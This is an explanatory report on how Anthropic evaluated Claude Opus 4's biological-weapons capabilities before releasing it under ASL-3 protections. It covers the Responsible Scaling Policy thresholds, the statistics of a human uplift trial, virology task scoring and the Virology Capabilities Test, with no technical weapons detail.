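# The biology evidence behind the precautionary ASL-3 designation of Claude Opus 4

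## The rule Anthropic was applying in May 2025

On 22 May 2025, the AI company Anthropic released its language model Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections than it had used for any earlier model, because it could not rule out that Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training obtain and use biological weapons. It released a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 4, on the same day under its ordinary protections.

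Both decisions followed from the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in which Anthropic promises not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless it has safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. The company published the first version in September 2023, and other AI developers later adopted similar policies. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) applied to the two Claude 4 models and took effect eight days before their release. According to the version history on Anthropic's website, this version only narrowed the range of insiders against whom the company must guard its models, and the weapons rules date from October 2024 and March 2025. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) no longer attaches a fixed list of controls to each future level of capability.

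The policy is voluntary. On the day of the release, Perrigo pointed out in TIME (*New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*) that Anthropic judges its own compliance and that a breach carries no outside penalty except possible damage to the company's reputation.

### Safety levels and thresholds

An AI Safety Level (ASL) Standard is a set of protections that limit what users can get out of a model (deployment) and make its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, harder to steal (security). Anthropic took the idea from biosafety levels, the graded precautions that laboratories use for dangerous organisms. Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) starts the scale at ASL-1, for systems as limited as a chess-playing bot.

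Until May 2025, Anthropic had released all its models under ASL-2. Under that standard, it trains a model to refuse harmful requests, runs automated detection of misuse, publishes a description of the model and its tests, and pays outsiders who report ways around the safeguards. Its security must stop most opportunistic attackers. ASL-3 is much stricter. The deployment measures must withstand persistent attempts to misuse the dangerous capability, and the security measures must protect the weights from criminal gangs, terrorist organisations and corporate spies. ASL-3 does not cover state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, or the ten or so non-state groups with the resources of a state. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the main deployment measure added for Opus 4 was a set of classifiers, which are separate language models that read Claude's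 inputs and outputs and block a narrow range of material, at first only material about biological weapons. Anthropic counted more than 100 security controls.

Since October 2024, the levels have referred only to protections. Anthropic previously used them for models too, and people still speak loosely of "an ASL-3 model". Strictly, ASL-3 is a standard of protection that Anthropic chooses to apply to a model. A model needs the next standard up when it reaches a Capability Threshold, a level of dangerous ability that Anthropic specifies in advance.

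The threshold at issue for Opus 4 was CBRN-3, which concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the body of its policy, Anthropic defines it as the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering, "create/obtain and deploy CBRN weapons". An appendix defines it slightly differently, as the ability to give people with a basic scientific or technical education significant help in "obtaining, producing, or deploying" such weapons. The change from "and" to "or" could matter, because a model that helped a novice obtain a pathogen but not spread it would arguably meet only the second definition. Anthropic used both definitions in its May 2025 documents and did not say which governs.

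The appendix also sets out the comparison Anthropic makes, between what attackers could do with full access to the model and what they could do with the online resources of 2023. Anthropic assumes that the attackers have money and up to a year, but no specialist expertise at the start. With the baseline fixed in 2023, a new model does not count as harmless merely because other recent chatbots already give the same help. Anthropic concedes in a footnote that the comparison is hard to make in practice. In another, it says that it is unsure how to choose a specific threshold and that it keeps a confidential list of the capabilities that would lead it to act. The policy also gives no number for "significantly", so the public cannot see exactly where the threshold is.

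In March 2025, Anthropic added CBRN-4, the threshold above CBRN-3. A model reaches it if it can "substantially uplift CBRN development capabilities of moderately resourced state programs" that already have expert teams, for example by designing novel weapons, greatly speeding up existing processes or achieving a "dramatic reduction in technical barriers". Under the more concrete version in the appendix, the model would have to raise a team with the skills of newly qualified PhD biologists to roughly the level of a world-class state bioweapons team. Anthropic expected CBRN-4 to require an ASL-4 Standard, which it had not yet written.

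That gap drew criticism on the day of the release. Lovely (2025), in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, recalled that Anthropic had promised in its 2023 policy to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, including the warning-sign tests that would show a model was getting close. A spokesperson called the 2023 text outdated, and Anthropic later added that the current policy defines capability thresholds for ASL-4. Both points are correct, but the second answers only part of the complaint, since a threshold is much less specific than a test for it. According to the changelog to version 2.2, Anthropic dropped the commitment, reasoning that dangerous capabilities do not naturally arrive in neat levels.

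### Why the public evidence is about biology

CBRN-3 covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but Anthropic's own tests covered only biological ones. Anthropic says in its *System Card* (2025), the technical report that accompanied the two models, that it concentrates on the biological risks with the largest consequences, such as pandemics. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, explained to Perrigo that most of the other things a terrorist could do might kill ten or a hundred people, whereas COVID killed millions.

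Anthropic relied on partners to assess non-biological risks. For chemical risks, it drew on analysis by the UK AI Security Institute and the US AI Safety Institute, both government bodies. The US National Nuclear Security Administration has evaluated Claude models for nuclear and radiological risks since February 2024. To protect nuclear secrets, the agency shares only high-level metrics and guidance with Anthropic, which does not publish them. Outsiders can therefore check very little of the evidence behind the Opus 4 decision beyond the biology.

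Within biology, Anthropic was worried about a model that could help a determined person through a long process with many steps that demand knowledge and skill and often go wrong. This is why many of its tests involve whole plans and multi-step tasks as well as quiz questions. Anthropic does not design its ASL-3 measures to hide the isolated facts that anyone can find about dangerous agents.

### What Anthropic had to show

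Anthropic's policy requires a comprehensive assessment only when a model is "notably more capable" than the last one assessed. A model meets this standard after a fourfold rise in effective compute, which combines computing power with improvements in algorithms, or after six months, which Anthropic treats as enough time for better fine-tuning and prompting to add up. The officer in charge of the policy can also order an assessment at any time.

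In that assessment Anthropic has to show that the model is unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". Post-training enhancements are ways to get more out of a finished model, such as writing better prompts, connecting it to software tools or training it further on a small set of examples. They count as widely accessible if a moderately resourced group could manage them without building much custom infrastructure or knowing trade secrets. Anthropic therefore wants some margin below the threshold at the time of testing, in case someone steals the model or modifies it in the following months.

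The policy calls this the "required showing", and it has four parts.

*Threat model mapping* comes first because it determines what to test. Anthropic must set out the most likely and most consequential ways people could misuse the model. For each, it must identify the attackers, the route they take, the step at which the model's ability would be the bottleneck, and the resulting harm. It must also make a compelling case that it has not left out any route that carries a substantial share of the risk.

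The *evaluations* must then provide strong evidence that the model lacks the skills those routes require. Anthropic has to explain the results and check that they reflect the model's abilities and not a flaw in the test. For example, a low score on a biology task is not evidence of safety if it resulted from a crash in the software around the model. The assessment also includes any findings from outside evaluators.

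*Elicitation* means getting the best performance from the model that a realistic attacker could get. Anthropic must assume that attackers may bypass the model's refusals or steal its weights, so it must test versions without the safety training that could hide an ability. It must also consider how much expert prompting, extra tools and fine-tuning would improve performance. This part of the rule is satisfied only if researchers with enough resources to stand in for those attackers still cannot get sufficiently useful help from the model.

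*Forecasting* is the loosest of the four. Anthropic informally estimates how much further training and better elicitation will raise the results before the next round of testing. It describes this kind of forecasting as an open research question.

If all this succeeds, the model stays under ASL-2. If it fails, Anthropic commits in section 3.3 to "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". It must then upgrade to the ASL-3 protections and confirm in a follow-up assessment that the model does not need ASL-4.

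Under this rule, the stricter protections apply unless Anthropic can show, to its own satisfaction, that a model cannot help a novice build a weapon. A model stays at ASL-2 only if there is good evidence that it is well below CBRN-3. Good evidence that it is above the threshold leads to ASL-3, and so does uncertainty. In a footnote, Anthropic warned that there might be a substantial period in which models are not demonstrably close to the threshold but the company still cannot rule the risk out.

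The case for ASL-2 can also fail for reasons that have little to do with the model. Once every new model scores above the level that was supposed to signal danger, a test is saturated and no longer provides evidence of safety. Unless someone builds a harder test, the case gets weaker.

In one respect the rule is less strict than it sounds, because phrases such as "strong evidence" and "compelling case" leave a great deal to Anthropic's judgement. The 2023 policy relied on tests specified in advance. Anthropic replaced them in October 2024 with the broader argument just described, because fixed tests might miss new risks or raise the alarm too early, and because its best tests kept changing. Those reasons are fair, but as a result no score written into the policy obliges the company to act.

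### How the tests feed the decision

Most of the tests are rule-out evaluations, on which a low score shows that a model is below a threshold. A high score removes a reason for thinking the model safe, which may be all that matters under this policy, but it does not prove that the model is dangerous. Rule-in evaluations are harder, and a high score on one shows that a model has crossed the threshold. They usually require trials with human participants, which makes them slow and complicated to run. Some tests have both a lower and an upper cutoff, and a score between the two is inconclusive. Anthropic gave priority to rule-out tests for the Claude 4 models, so its evidence was better suited to showing that a model was below a threshold than to showing that it had crossed one. Anthropic also keeps some thresholds and results secret because they are sensitive, though it shares the complete assessment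 with its red-teaming and pre-deployment testing partners.

To meet the elicitation requirement, Anthropic uses helpful-only models, which lack the training that makes Claude refuse harmful requests. Testers can't learn from a refusal whether the model knows the answer. Anthropic also tests snapshots, which are versions of a model from different points in its training. For both Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, it tested several snapshots with safety training, several helpful-only ones and the final release candidates. Where it could, it ran each in standard mode and in "extended thinking" mode, in which the model reasons at greater length before answering.

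Some snapshots did better on weapons tests and others on hacking or autonomous work. Anthropic compiled the scores of every snapshot into the report for the decision makers, an approach it called conservative. It had described the same practice for its previous model as reporting the highest score that any version achieved. The decision makers in effect saw a composite of the best performances, possibly more capable than any single model a customer could use. The public system card mostly gives scores for the final model, so the published scores may not be the ones that most influenced the decision.

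Anthropic's Frontier Red Team runs the tests and writes up the findings in a Capability Report. The Alignment Stress Testing team then writes an independent critique of the report. The report and the critique go to the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive, who make the decision. Kaplan, a co-founder, had been Responsible Scaling Officer since October 2024. Before a release, he and the chief executive share their decision and the supporting documents with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic set up to help hold it to account.

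Outsiders can contribute to this process but don't decide its outcome. Anthropic consulted external experts on the final results, and the British and American government institutes ran their own tests of Opus 4 before its release. The policy also provides for a yearly third-party review of whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not of whether it reached the right answer.

Anthropic had been through the same process in February 2025, when it released Claude Sonnet 3.7 under ASL-2 after concluding that the model was sufficiently far from CBRN-3. The results were complicated enough that the two teams went through several rounds of argument instead of the usual single critique. People with access to the model wrote better plans in the weapons-planning trials, though every plan still contained errors that would have made it fail. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* warns of a "substantial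 probability that our next model may require ASL-3 safeguards". Anthropic later said that after this launch it decided to put the ASL-3 protections on its next most advanced model even if it had not yet established that they were necessary. It wanted the protections working before it needed them, and it expected the first attempt to need fixing. It also had a commercial reason to prepare early, because if a model fails the required showing and the ASL-3 protections are not ready, Anthropic must find interim measures that give the same assurance or keep the model off the market. Anthropic had therefore prepared for inconclusive results before the final results for Opus 4 came in.

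## The trial of whether Claude helped people plan a bioweapon

Anthropic defines CBRN-3 by how much a model helps people, so the test closest to that definition was its bioweapons acquisition uplift trial, which used human participants. The company asked them to plan how a hypothetical attacker would obtain a biological weapon, gave some of them a version of Claude without safeguards, and compared the plans. "Uplift" means how much better people do with the model than with the internet alone. Anthropic reports it as the average score of the group with Claude divided by the average score of the group without.

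Such trials are rare. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, compared seven AI developers and listed a human uplift trial only for Anthropic. Ho and Berg (2025) point out in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, that OpenAI and Meta had tried the method on older models.

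### How the trial worked

Anthropic used groups of 8 to 10 people and gave them up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan. The control group had only basic internet resources. The other groups had the internet plus either Claude Opus 4 or Claude Sonnet 4, with extended thinking and a Research feature that searches the web at length. Participants could use any software, but Anthropic gave them no hints about how to use it. Anthropic recruited them through SepalAI and Mercor, two companies that supply paid contributors for training and testing AI.

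The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans on a detailed rubric covering the key steps of the acquisition pathway. Anthropic has not published the rubric. It explains only that scores on end-to-end tasks like this one measure how close, in biomolecular terms, a person's output came to a working solution, so a plan can earn partial credit. The results also count critical failures, which are errors serious enough to make a plan fail.

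A high score does not mean that a plan would work. According to Anthropic, one participant in the earlier round of trials, on Claude Sonnet 3.7, scored 91% even though every plan in that round would have failed.

Some participants in that earlier round were Anthropic employees. Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* calls the experiments small, and the employees and outside recruits did not all use the same version of the model. For the Claude 4 trial, Anthropic contracted outside participants, which was probably an improvement. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI, warns that AI company staff may be more technically sophisticated than many attackers and may help one another when they are supposed to work alone.

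Anthropic calls the participants novices but does not describe their education or how much biology they knew. It also does not explain how it divided them into groups, how it motivated them, or whether the graders knew which plans came from people with access to Claude. McCaslin and colleagues cite this trial as an example of a valuable test that may be worth less because outsiders cannot scrutinise the method. Some secrecy about the rubric is reasonable, since a marking scheme for bioweapon plans could help someone write such a plan, but describing the participants' education seems unlikely to help an attacker.

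It is also hard to keep the control group from using AI. The baseline is meant to be the internet of 2023, but by 2025 many search engines displayed AI-written answers, and a participant could consult an ordinary chatbot in the evening. Anthropic does not describe how it prevented this. Any such use of AI would have raised the control group's score and made Claude's uplift look smaller than it was. McCaslin and colleagues interviewed practitioners who found that people in these studies often use the AI less than researchers expect, which also makes the uplift look smaller.

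### The scores

The control group averaged 25% ± 13%, compared with 42% ± 11% for people with Sonnet 4 and 63% ± 13% for people with Opus 4. Anthropic calculated an uplift of 1.70× for Sonnet 4 and 2.53× for Opus 4. Every participant's plan, with or without Claude, had critical failures and would not have worked as written.

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (September 2025) adds that participants with the Claude 4 models had "substantially fewer critical failures" than the control group. It contrasts the trial's results with those of a similar experiment in 2023, in which plans written with language models did not differ significantly from plans written with the internet alone.

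The participants who were given Sonnet 4 used an earlier snapshot of the model, which Anthropic thinks was probably less capable than the released version. The released model's uplift may therefore have been higher than the measured 1.70×, but nobody measured it before release.

Anthropic also gives a new uplift figure for the older Sonnet 3.7, 1.53×, based on a rubric that Deloitte had since updated. Three months earlier, Anthropic had reported about 2.1×, with scores rising from 24% to 50% among SepalAI's participants and from 27% to 57% among Anthropic's employees. The model had not changed, but the new rubric lowered the result by more than a quarter. Anthropic does not explain what Deloitte changed.

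Regrading the old result was right, because otherwise the comparison between generations would mix two scales. Regrading lowered that result from 2.1× to 1.53×, which makes Opus 4's 2.53× a large increase rather than a modest one and puts Sonnet 4 barely ahead of its predecessor.

### Why a result below the line was not good enough

Anthropic's threat analysis indicated that an uplift of 2.8× or less in the trial would keep the risk acceptable, and that an uplift of 5× or more, or a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, would create significant additional risk. A result between 2.8× and 5× would be inconclusive.

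Opus 4's 2.53× is below the lower threshold. Taken literally, this means the risk was acceptable and the trial supported releasing the model under ASL-2, but Anthropic concluded that the result was "sufficiently close that we are unable to rule out ASL-3". Kaplan told Perrigo that Anthropic was not claiming to know the model was risky, only that "it's close enough that we can't rule it out".

The only reason Anthropic gives is that the result was close to the threshold. This reason is stronger than it may look, because the policy requires a margin for later improvements to a model, and a result just under the threshold leaves little of it. With a control score of 25%, the threshold of 2.8× uplift corresponds to an average of 70%. The Opus 4 group averaged seven points less, a gap that better prompts or more practice with the model might plausibly close.

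The result could also have landed on the other side of the line by chance. If the control group had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%, the same Opus 4 scores would have given an uplift of exactly 2.8×. In a group of nine, one person's plan scoring about 23 points lower would have reduced the average by that much.

Replacing the rubric lowered Sonnet 3.7's uplift from about 2.1× to 1.53×, a much bigger change than the gap between 2.53× and 2.8×. Anthropic kept the thresholds it had in February, when Deloitte was using the old rubric. If the old rubric had raised Opus 4's uplift in the same proportion as Sonnet 3.7's, the result would have been about 3.5×, well inside the inconclusive zone. Outsiders can't tell whether it would have, and the new rubric may well be better. But a gap of one tenth deserves little weight when a change of rubric can move the result by a quarter.

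Every plan had critical failures that would have made it fail, so Opus 4 did not help any participant produce a sound plan in the two days they had. Anthropic had relied on the same kind of evidence when it cleared Sonnet 3.7. The result is some reassurance, but less than Anthropic's policy calls for, because the policy assumes attackers with up to a year, who could discover that a step has failed and try to fix it.

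Critics could fairly object that the threshold's purpose is unclear if a result below it does not count as below it. Anthropic never published how close is too close. It accepted about 2.1× in February (on the old rubric) but did not accept 2.53× in May, so the working limit was presumably somewhere in between, but no outsider could have predicted the decision on Opus 4 from the published numbers. Anthropic used its discretion to be more careful in this case, but it could use the same discretion to be less careful in another.

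### How much groups of nine can show

Anthropic does not define the ± signs in the results, and their meaning matters for the verdicts on both models. They could be standard deviations, which describe how widely individual participants' scores spread around the average, or 95% margins of error, which describe how uncertain the average is. In the same system card, Anthropic puts ± signs after its refusal rates and refers to the "margin of error" there. This is only weak evidence that the trial results also use margins of error, because different teams probably wrote those chapters.

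The ranges in the following table were calculated for this report from Anthropic's averages, assuming nine people in each group. Anthropic has not published equivalent ranges.

| Model | Uplift | 95% range if ± is a standard deviation | 95% range if ± is a 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.53× | 1.75× to 3.6× | 1.4× to 4.4× |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.70× | 1.15× to 2.5× | 0.9× to 3.0× |

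If the control group's ± 13 points is a standard deviation, dividing it by the square root of nine gives a standard error of 4.3 points. That is 17% of the control group's average of 25 and 7% of the Opus 4 group's average of 63. Relative errors in a ratio combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives about 19%. On a logarithmic scale, as is usual for ratios, the 95% range runs from the measured uplift divided by 1.44 to the measured uplift multiplied by 1.44. If ± 13 is already a 95% margin, the underlying errors are about 1.5 times as large and the factor is 1.75. Both sets of ranges are a little too narrow for groups this small, and they cover only chance differences in who took part, not flaws in the rubric or the control group.

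For Opus 4, the conclusion is the same under either meaning of ±. Both ranges include 2.8× and end below 5×. Treated as rough probability distributions, they give about a 30% chance that the true uplift was above 2.8× if the ± signs are standard deviations, and about 35% if they are margins. Anthropic could not responsibly have said that it had ruled out an uplift above 2.8×. Both ranges are also entirely above 1×, so Opus 4 almost certainly helped people write better plans.

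The meaning of the ± signs does matter for Sonnet 4. If they are standard deviations, the whole range lies below 2.8× and the chance that the true uplift is above that threshold is less than 1%. The trial then supports Anthropic's conclusion that Sonnet 4 does not meet the ASL-3 bar. If they are margins, the range extends from below 1× to 3.0×, and the chance rises to about 5%. The trial then could not rule out that Sonnet 4 gave no help. Anthropic's conclusion would still probably be right, but the trial alone would not establish it with the usual 95% confidence, and the company would also need evidence from its other tests.

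The trial tested a weaker snapshot of Sonnet 4 than the one released, which adds uncertainty that the error ranges don't include. To reach the 2.8× threshold, though, the released model would have had to raise its group's average from 42% to 70%. That 28-point increase is larger than the 21-point gap between the Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 groups, so the released Sonnet 4 would have had to beat Opus 4's result in this trial. This is hard to believe, because Sonnet 4 did worse than Opus 4 on most of the other biology tests.

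To distinguish an uplift of 2.53× from one of 2.8× with 95% confidence, Anthropic would have needed a much bigger trial, with well over a hundred people in each group, even if the ± signs are standard deviations. Most of the uncertainty comes from the control group, because its average was lower and an error of a few points therefore changes the ratio more. Doubling the Opus 4 group would hardly have narrowed the 95% confidence interval. Doubling the control group would have narrowed it more, but the interval would still have included 2.8×.

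McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that uplift studies are long and expensive, and that small ones can be informative if researchers don't overstate the results. Anthropic did reasonably well at this with Opus 4, claiming only that it could not tell. It made a stronger claim about Sonnet 4, despite having tested the weaker snapshot as well as using the small groups.

### An upper line that no plan could reach

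The upper line has a more basic problem. Ho and Berg ask whether an uplift of 5× over a baseline of 25% means that people with the model must score 125%. They observe that this would make sense if scores could go above 100%, but that Anthropic does not give the range of possible scores. If 100% is the maximum, the highest possible uplift over this control group was 4×, so even a model that led every participant to a perfect plan would have landed in the inconclusive zone.

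Stein-Perlman (2025) called the trial's thresholds "absurd" in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. He also complained that Anthropic mentions thresholds for many of its tests but mostly does not explain what they mean.

The 5× line may have ended up out of reach partly because it was meant for a different kind of trial, though that does not make it sensible for this one. In the system card for Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic explained that its 2.8× and 5× lines described a "real-world" uplift trial, and that it was adopting similar ones for the written exercise. In a real-world trial, the baseline would be very low. If one novice in a hundred could succeed with the internet alone, an uplift of 5× would mean that five in a hundred succeeded. In the written exercise, the control group already gets a quarter of the marks, so five times its score would be more than full marks.

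Anthropic also does not define the alternative criterion, a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8. The most natural meaning would be the model group's average minus the control group's. With a control average of 25%, the model group would then need 105%, which is also impossible. Ho and Berg suggest that Anthropic may have divided the difference between the averages by the model group's average. An uplift of 5× gives exactly 0.8 on that formula, so the two criteria would be equivalent, and even a perfect score by the model group would reach only 0.75.

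A third possibility comes from the Sonnet 3.7 card, where Anthropic reported that it had pre-registered (fixed before seeing the results) an average score of 80% in the model group as a sign of ASL-3 capability. It took scores below 50% to suggest that several key steps were wrong. The criterion makes sense if "raw uplift" is an imprecise name for that 80% score. The score corresponds to an uplift of 3.2×, people could reach it, and Opus 4's 63% falls between the two thresholds, as expected for an inconclusive result. This reading is a guess, but it is the only one of the three under which the trial could have counted as strong evidence that a model was dangerous.

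None of this undermines the decision on Opus 4, which depended on the 2.8× line. That line required a score of 70%, which was well within reach, and Ho and Berg agreed that ASL-3 capabilities were hard to rule out. The flaw matters more for deciding whether a model has definitely crossed the threshold, because if scores stop at 100%, no model could have met the 5× criterion in this trial.

Anthropic later ran a trial with cutoffs that participants could reach. The system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a later model, describes asking PhD-level experts to write a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus, a task aimed at the next capability threshold. Anthropic pre-registered two warning signs, an uplift of more than 2× and an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of a possible 18. People with Opus 4 had an uplift of 1.82× and averaged 8.36 critical failures. The 1.82× cannot be compared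 with the 2.53× from the first trial because the task and the participants were different, but the cutoffs were an improvement. Anthropic's figures imply that the control group in the Opus 4 round scored roughly 27%, so an uplift of 2× needed a score of about 55%. Anthropic also set a cutoff for critical failures, having published no such cutoff for the May trial.

### What a written plan can stand in for

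The evidence so far concerns how well people write. Anthropic calls text-based trials "substantially weaker proxies for real-world scenarios" because a real attacker also needs materials, persistence and tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that is hard to put into words. Many of the practitioners whom McCaslin and colleagues interviewed were more critical and considered written planning exercises a highly dubious stand-in for a realistic threat.

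Anthropic responded by applying roughly the same thresholds to the written trial as it would to a real-world one, and called this conservative. The reasoning seems to be that a chatbot improves a written plan more than it improves laboratory skill, so uplift on paper will overstate uplift in practice. That must be right for a novice who cannot do the laboratory work at all.

It is not right in every case, because partial credit can understate how much a model improves the chance of success. If a project has ten steps that must all succeed, someone who gets each step right 80% of the time will finish it about 11% of the time. At 90% per step, the figure is about 35%. A rubric that gave equal marks for each step would record a rise from 80% to 90%, an uplift of barely 1.1×, while the chance of finishing the project more than tripled. Also, an obstacle that stops people with and without the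 model equally often lowers the danger but does not change the ratio between the two groups. The thresholds in the written trial may well be cautious, but Anthropic has not demonstrated that they are.

The time limit is another difference from a real attack, and there is a little evidence about its effect. In the trial with PhD-level experts, Anthropic gave participants two days in the Opus 4 round and four days in the Opus 4.5 round. The control group with four days scored higher on average. Extra time helps people without a model too, which may shrink the ratio, but people with a model can use it to find and fix their mistakes. It is hard to say which effect would be larger over a year.

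Anthropic uses what it calls a probabilistic model to judge the risk of real attacks from scores on written plans, but it admits to being unsure how those scores translate into real attacks. It has not published the model. Kaplan told Perrigo that someone could try to synthesise something like COVID and that "our modeling suggests that this might be possible". That went well beyond anything the participants had managed, since every one of their plans contained a fatal error. In September, Anthropic made the more modest and more defensible claim that its written trials demonstrate the "underlying plausibility" of an AI helping a non-expert attacker more than the internet would. By then it was also helping to fund a larger study in a laboratory.

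## The virology tests

Anthropic's virology tests measured what Claude could do by itself, unlike the uplift trial, which measured what people could do with its help. Two of the tests were long assignments in which Claude had to work through acquiring a virus from start to finish, and the third was a difficult quiz on laboratory troubleshooting. Opus 4 scored well on all three, but how much that matters depends on how Anthropic scored the assignments and on what a high quiz score can prove.

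### Two long tasks

Anthropic built the long-form virology tasks with Deloitte, Signature Science (a scientific consulting firm) and SecureBio (a nonprofit that works to prevent pandemics). Each task concerned a different biological agent, which Anthropic does not name. Claude worked as an AI agent, using software tools to carry out many steps in a row. It had to design a workflow, which seems to have largely involved designing genetic sequences on a computer, and write protocols, the instructions for the laboratory work. To succeed, it had to get every subtask right.

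Anthropic gave Claude specialised biology tools and rewrote the prompts after studying where it failed. Anthropic also examined whether the failures came from weak reasoning over long stretches, gaps in biological knowledge, or trouble operating the software. The cause matters because a model that only struggles with the software may succeed a few months later with better tools. Anthropic did not publish this analysis for the virology tasks.

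A score below 50% counts as evidence that the model is below the ASL-3 threshold, and a score above 80% counts as evidence that the model has crossed it. A score in between means more testing is needed. Anthropic does not explain why it chose 50% and 80%, and it gives no human scores for comparison.

| Task | Model | Score | Zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 ("max of 5") | Claude Opus 4 | 0.83 | Above the rule-in line |
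| Task 1 ("max of 5") | Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.55 | Middle |
| Task 2 ("pass@5") | Claude Opus 4 | 0.72 | Middle |
| Task 2 ("pass@5") | Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.635 | Middle |

Opus 4 scored 0.83 on task 1, three points above Anthropic's rule-in line, and was eight points below it on task 2. Anthropic says only that the model's performance on both tasks "increases our level of concern". It doesn't mention that the task 1 score is above the line, or explain what follows when a model crosses it on only one task. An attacker needs only one virus, so crossing the line on either task ought to count as some evidence of risk. Still, three points is a small margin for a score that came from the best of five attempts.

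Sonnet 4 scored above the rule-out threshold on both tasks but, as Anthropic notes, it "remains below our rule-in threshold". The case for keeping it at ASL-2 therefore had to come from other tests.

### What a best-of-five score means

Anthropic does not define "max of 5" or "pass@5", so a reader of the Opus 4 report has to guess what its virology scores mean. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, is meant to prevent such omissions. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared the reports on Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with that standard, and described all three as comparatively detailed for their time.

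As usually defined, max of 5 and pass@5 are both based on five attempts by the model. Max of 5 is the highest score among the five. If the attempts scored 40%, 55%, 60%, 62% and 83%, the max of 5 would be 83%, although the average would be 60%. Pass@5 is for attempts that either succeed or fail, and is the chance that at least one of the five succeeds.

Pass@5 can be high even when most attempts fail. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of five failures in a row is (1 − *p*)⁵, so pass@5 is 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵. Under these assumptions, Opus 4's pass@5 of 0.72 corresponds to success on about 22% of attempts, and Sonnet 4's 0.635 to about 18%. The 50% rule-out line likewise corresponds to roughly one success in eight attempts, and the 80% rule-in line to a little more than one in four.

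Real attempts are probably not independent, because some parts of a task are harder than others. In the extreme case, a model might always solve 72% of the problems and never solve the rest, so its pass@5 and its single-attempt score would both be 0.72. Anthropic has not published the single-attempt score for Opus 4, which could therefore be anywhere from about 22% to 72%.

The zone a model lands in also depends on how many attempts it is allowed, and Anthropic's choice of five was arbitrary. At success rates of 22% and 18%, Opus 4 would have crossed the 80% line with seven attempts and Sonnet 4 with eight.

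The two models' success rates on task 2, 22% and 18%, are also close. Anthropic would have needed about 700 independent attempts with each model to be confident that the difference was not due to chance, and it does not report how many it ran. Task 1, where Opus 4 was 28 points ahead, is much better evidence that Opus 4 was the more capable model.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows how far apart average and best scores can be. On one DNA-design task, Beam averaged 27.9% but scored 51.6% when only the best of three attempts on each problem counted. It ranked eleventh of 13 models by the average and fifth by the best attempts. The two scores show that Beam could produce good solutions but did not do so reliably.

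Best-of-five scoring overstates what an attacker would get if the attacker can't tell which attempt is the good one. Anthropic's graders could compare each answer with a working solution, but a novice would have five plausible documents and no solution to check them against. Picking one at random would give the novice only average quality, and trying all five in a laboratory would take a lot of time and money.

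But an attacker with a year to spare could ask many more than five times, so five attempts may be too few. Good answers are also easier to recognise for some parts of the work than for others. Software can catch certain errors in a sequence design (Reflection AI grades another of its DNA-design tasks entirely with automatic checks), whereas a mistake in a laboratory protocol may not show until someone tries it. Best-of-five scoring is therefore probably fair for the computer work but overstates how useful the laboratory instructions would be.

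Because only a model's best attempt counts, a score below 50% is good reason to think that a novice would not get much out of the model. A high score is harder to interpret, since it may reflect one good answer that a novice would never have picked out. Anthropic used the same score both to rule out danger and as evidence of it, so Opus 4's 0.83 is weaker evidence of danger than a score below 50% would have been of safety.

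### Where the improvement came from

According to Anthropic, the gains from Sonnet 3.7 to the Claude 4 models came mostly from sequence design. The published scores combine sequence design with protocols, so it isn't clear whether Claude's protocols were already good or had remained poor. Either way, the progress was mainly in work done on a computer, so the scores are little evidence that Claude had become better at guiding someone through laboratory work, where tacit knowledge matters most.

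On task 1, the final models scored higher than the helpful-only versions, even though refusals could have lowered the final models' scores. Anthropic does not explain the result, but the final versions may have been better at long tasks. If Anthropic had tested only helpful-only models, it would have underestimated what Claude could do. Claude's safety training also did not stop it from doing well on a task about acquiring a dangerous virus, at least as Anthropic worded the task.

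Sonnet 4 refused part of task 2, so Anthropic used a helpful-only version of the model for that part. The task 2 scores for both Claude 4 models, 0.72 and 0.635, are the best results across several snapshots. Choosing the highest of several results tends to favour a lucky one, and the best-of-five scoring had already introduced some of this bias. The scores are therefore upper estimates of what the released models could do.

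### The Virology Capabilities Test

The quiz, called the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), is much better documented. Götting and colleagues published it in April 2025, a month before Opus 4's release, as part of a joint project between SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. AI developers share it through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety and security.

SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes how the team wrote the test. They recruited virologists with an average of nearly six years of research experience, and 68 of them submitted a total of more than 500 questions from their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed each question without knowing who had written it. The team then removed any question that non-experts could answer by searching the web. Of the 322 questions left, 221 include an image. A typical question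 describes an experiment and asks what went wrong or what to do next. SecureBio left out general laboratory methods and a small amount of material that it considered too hazardous.

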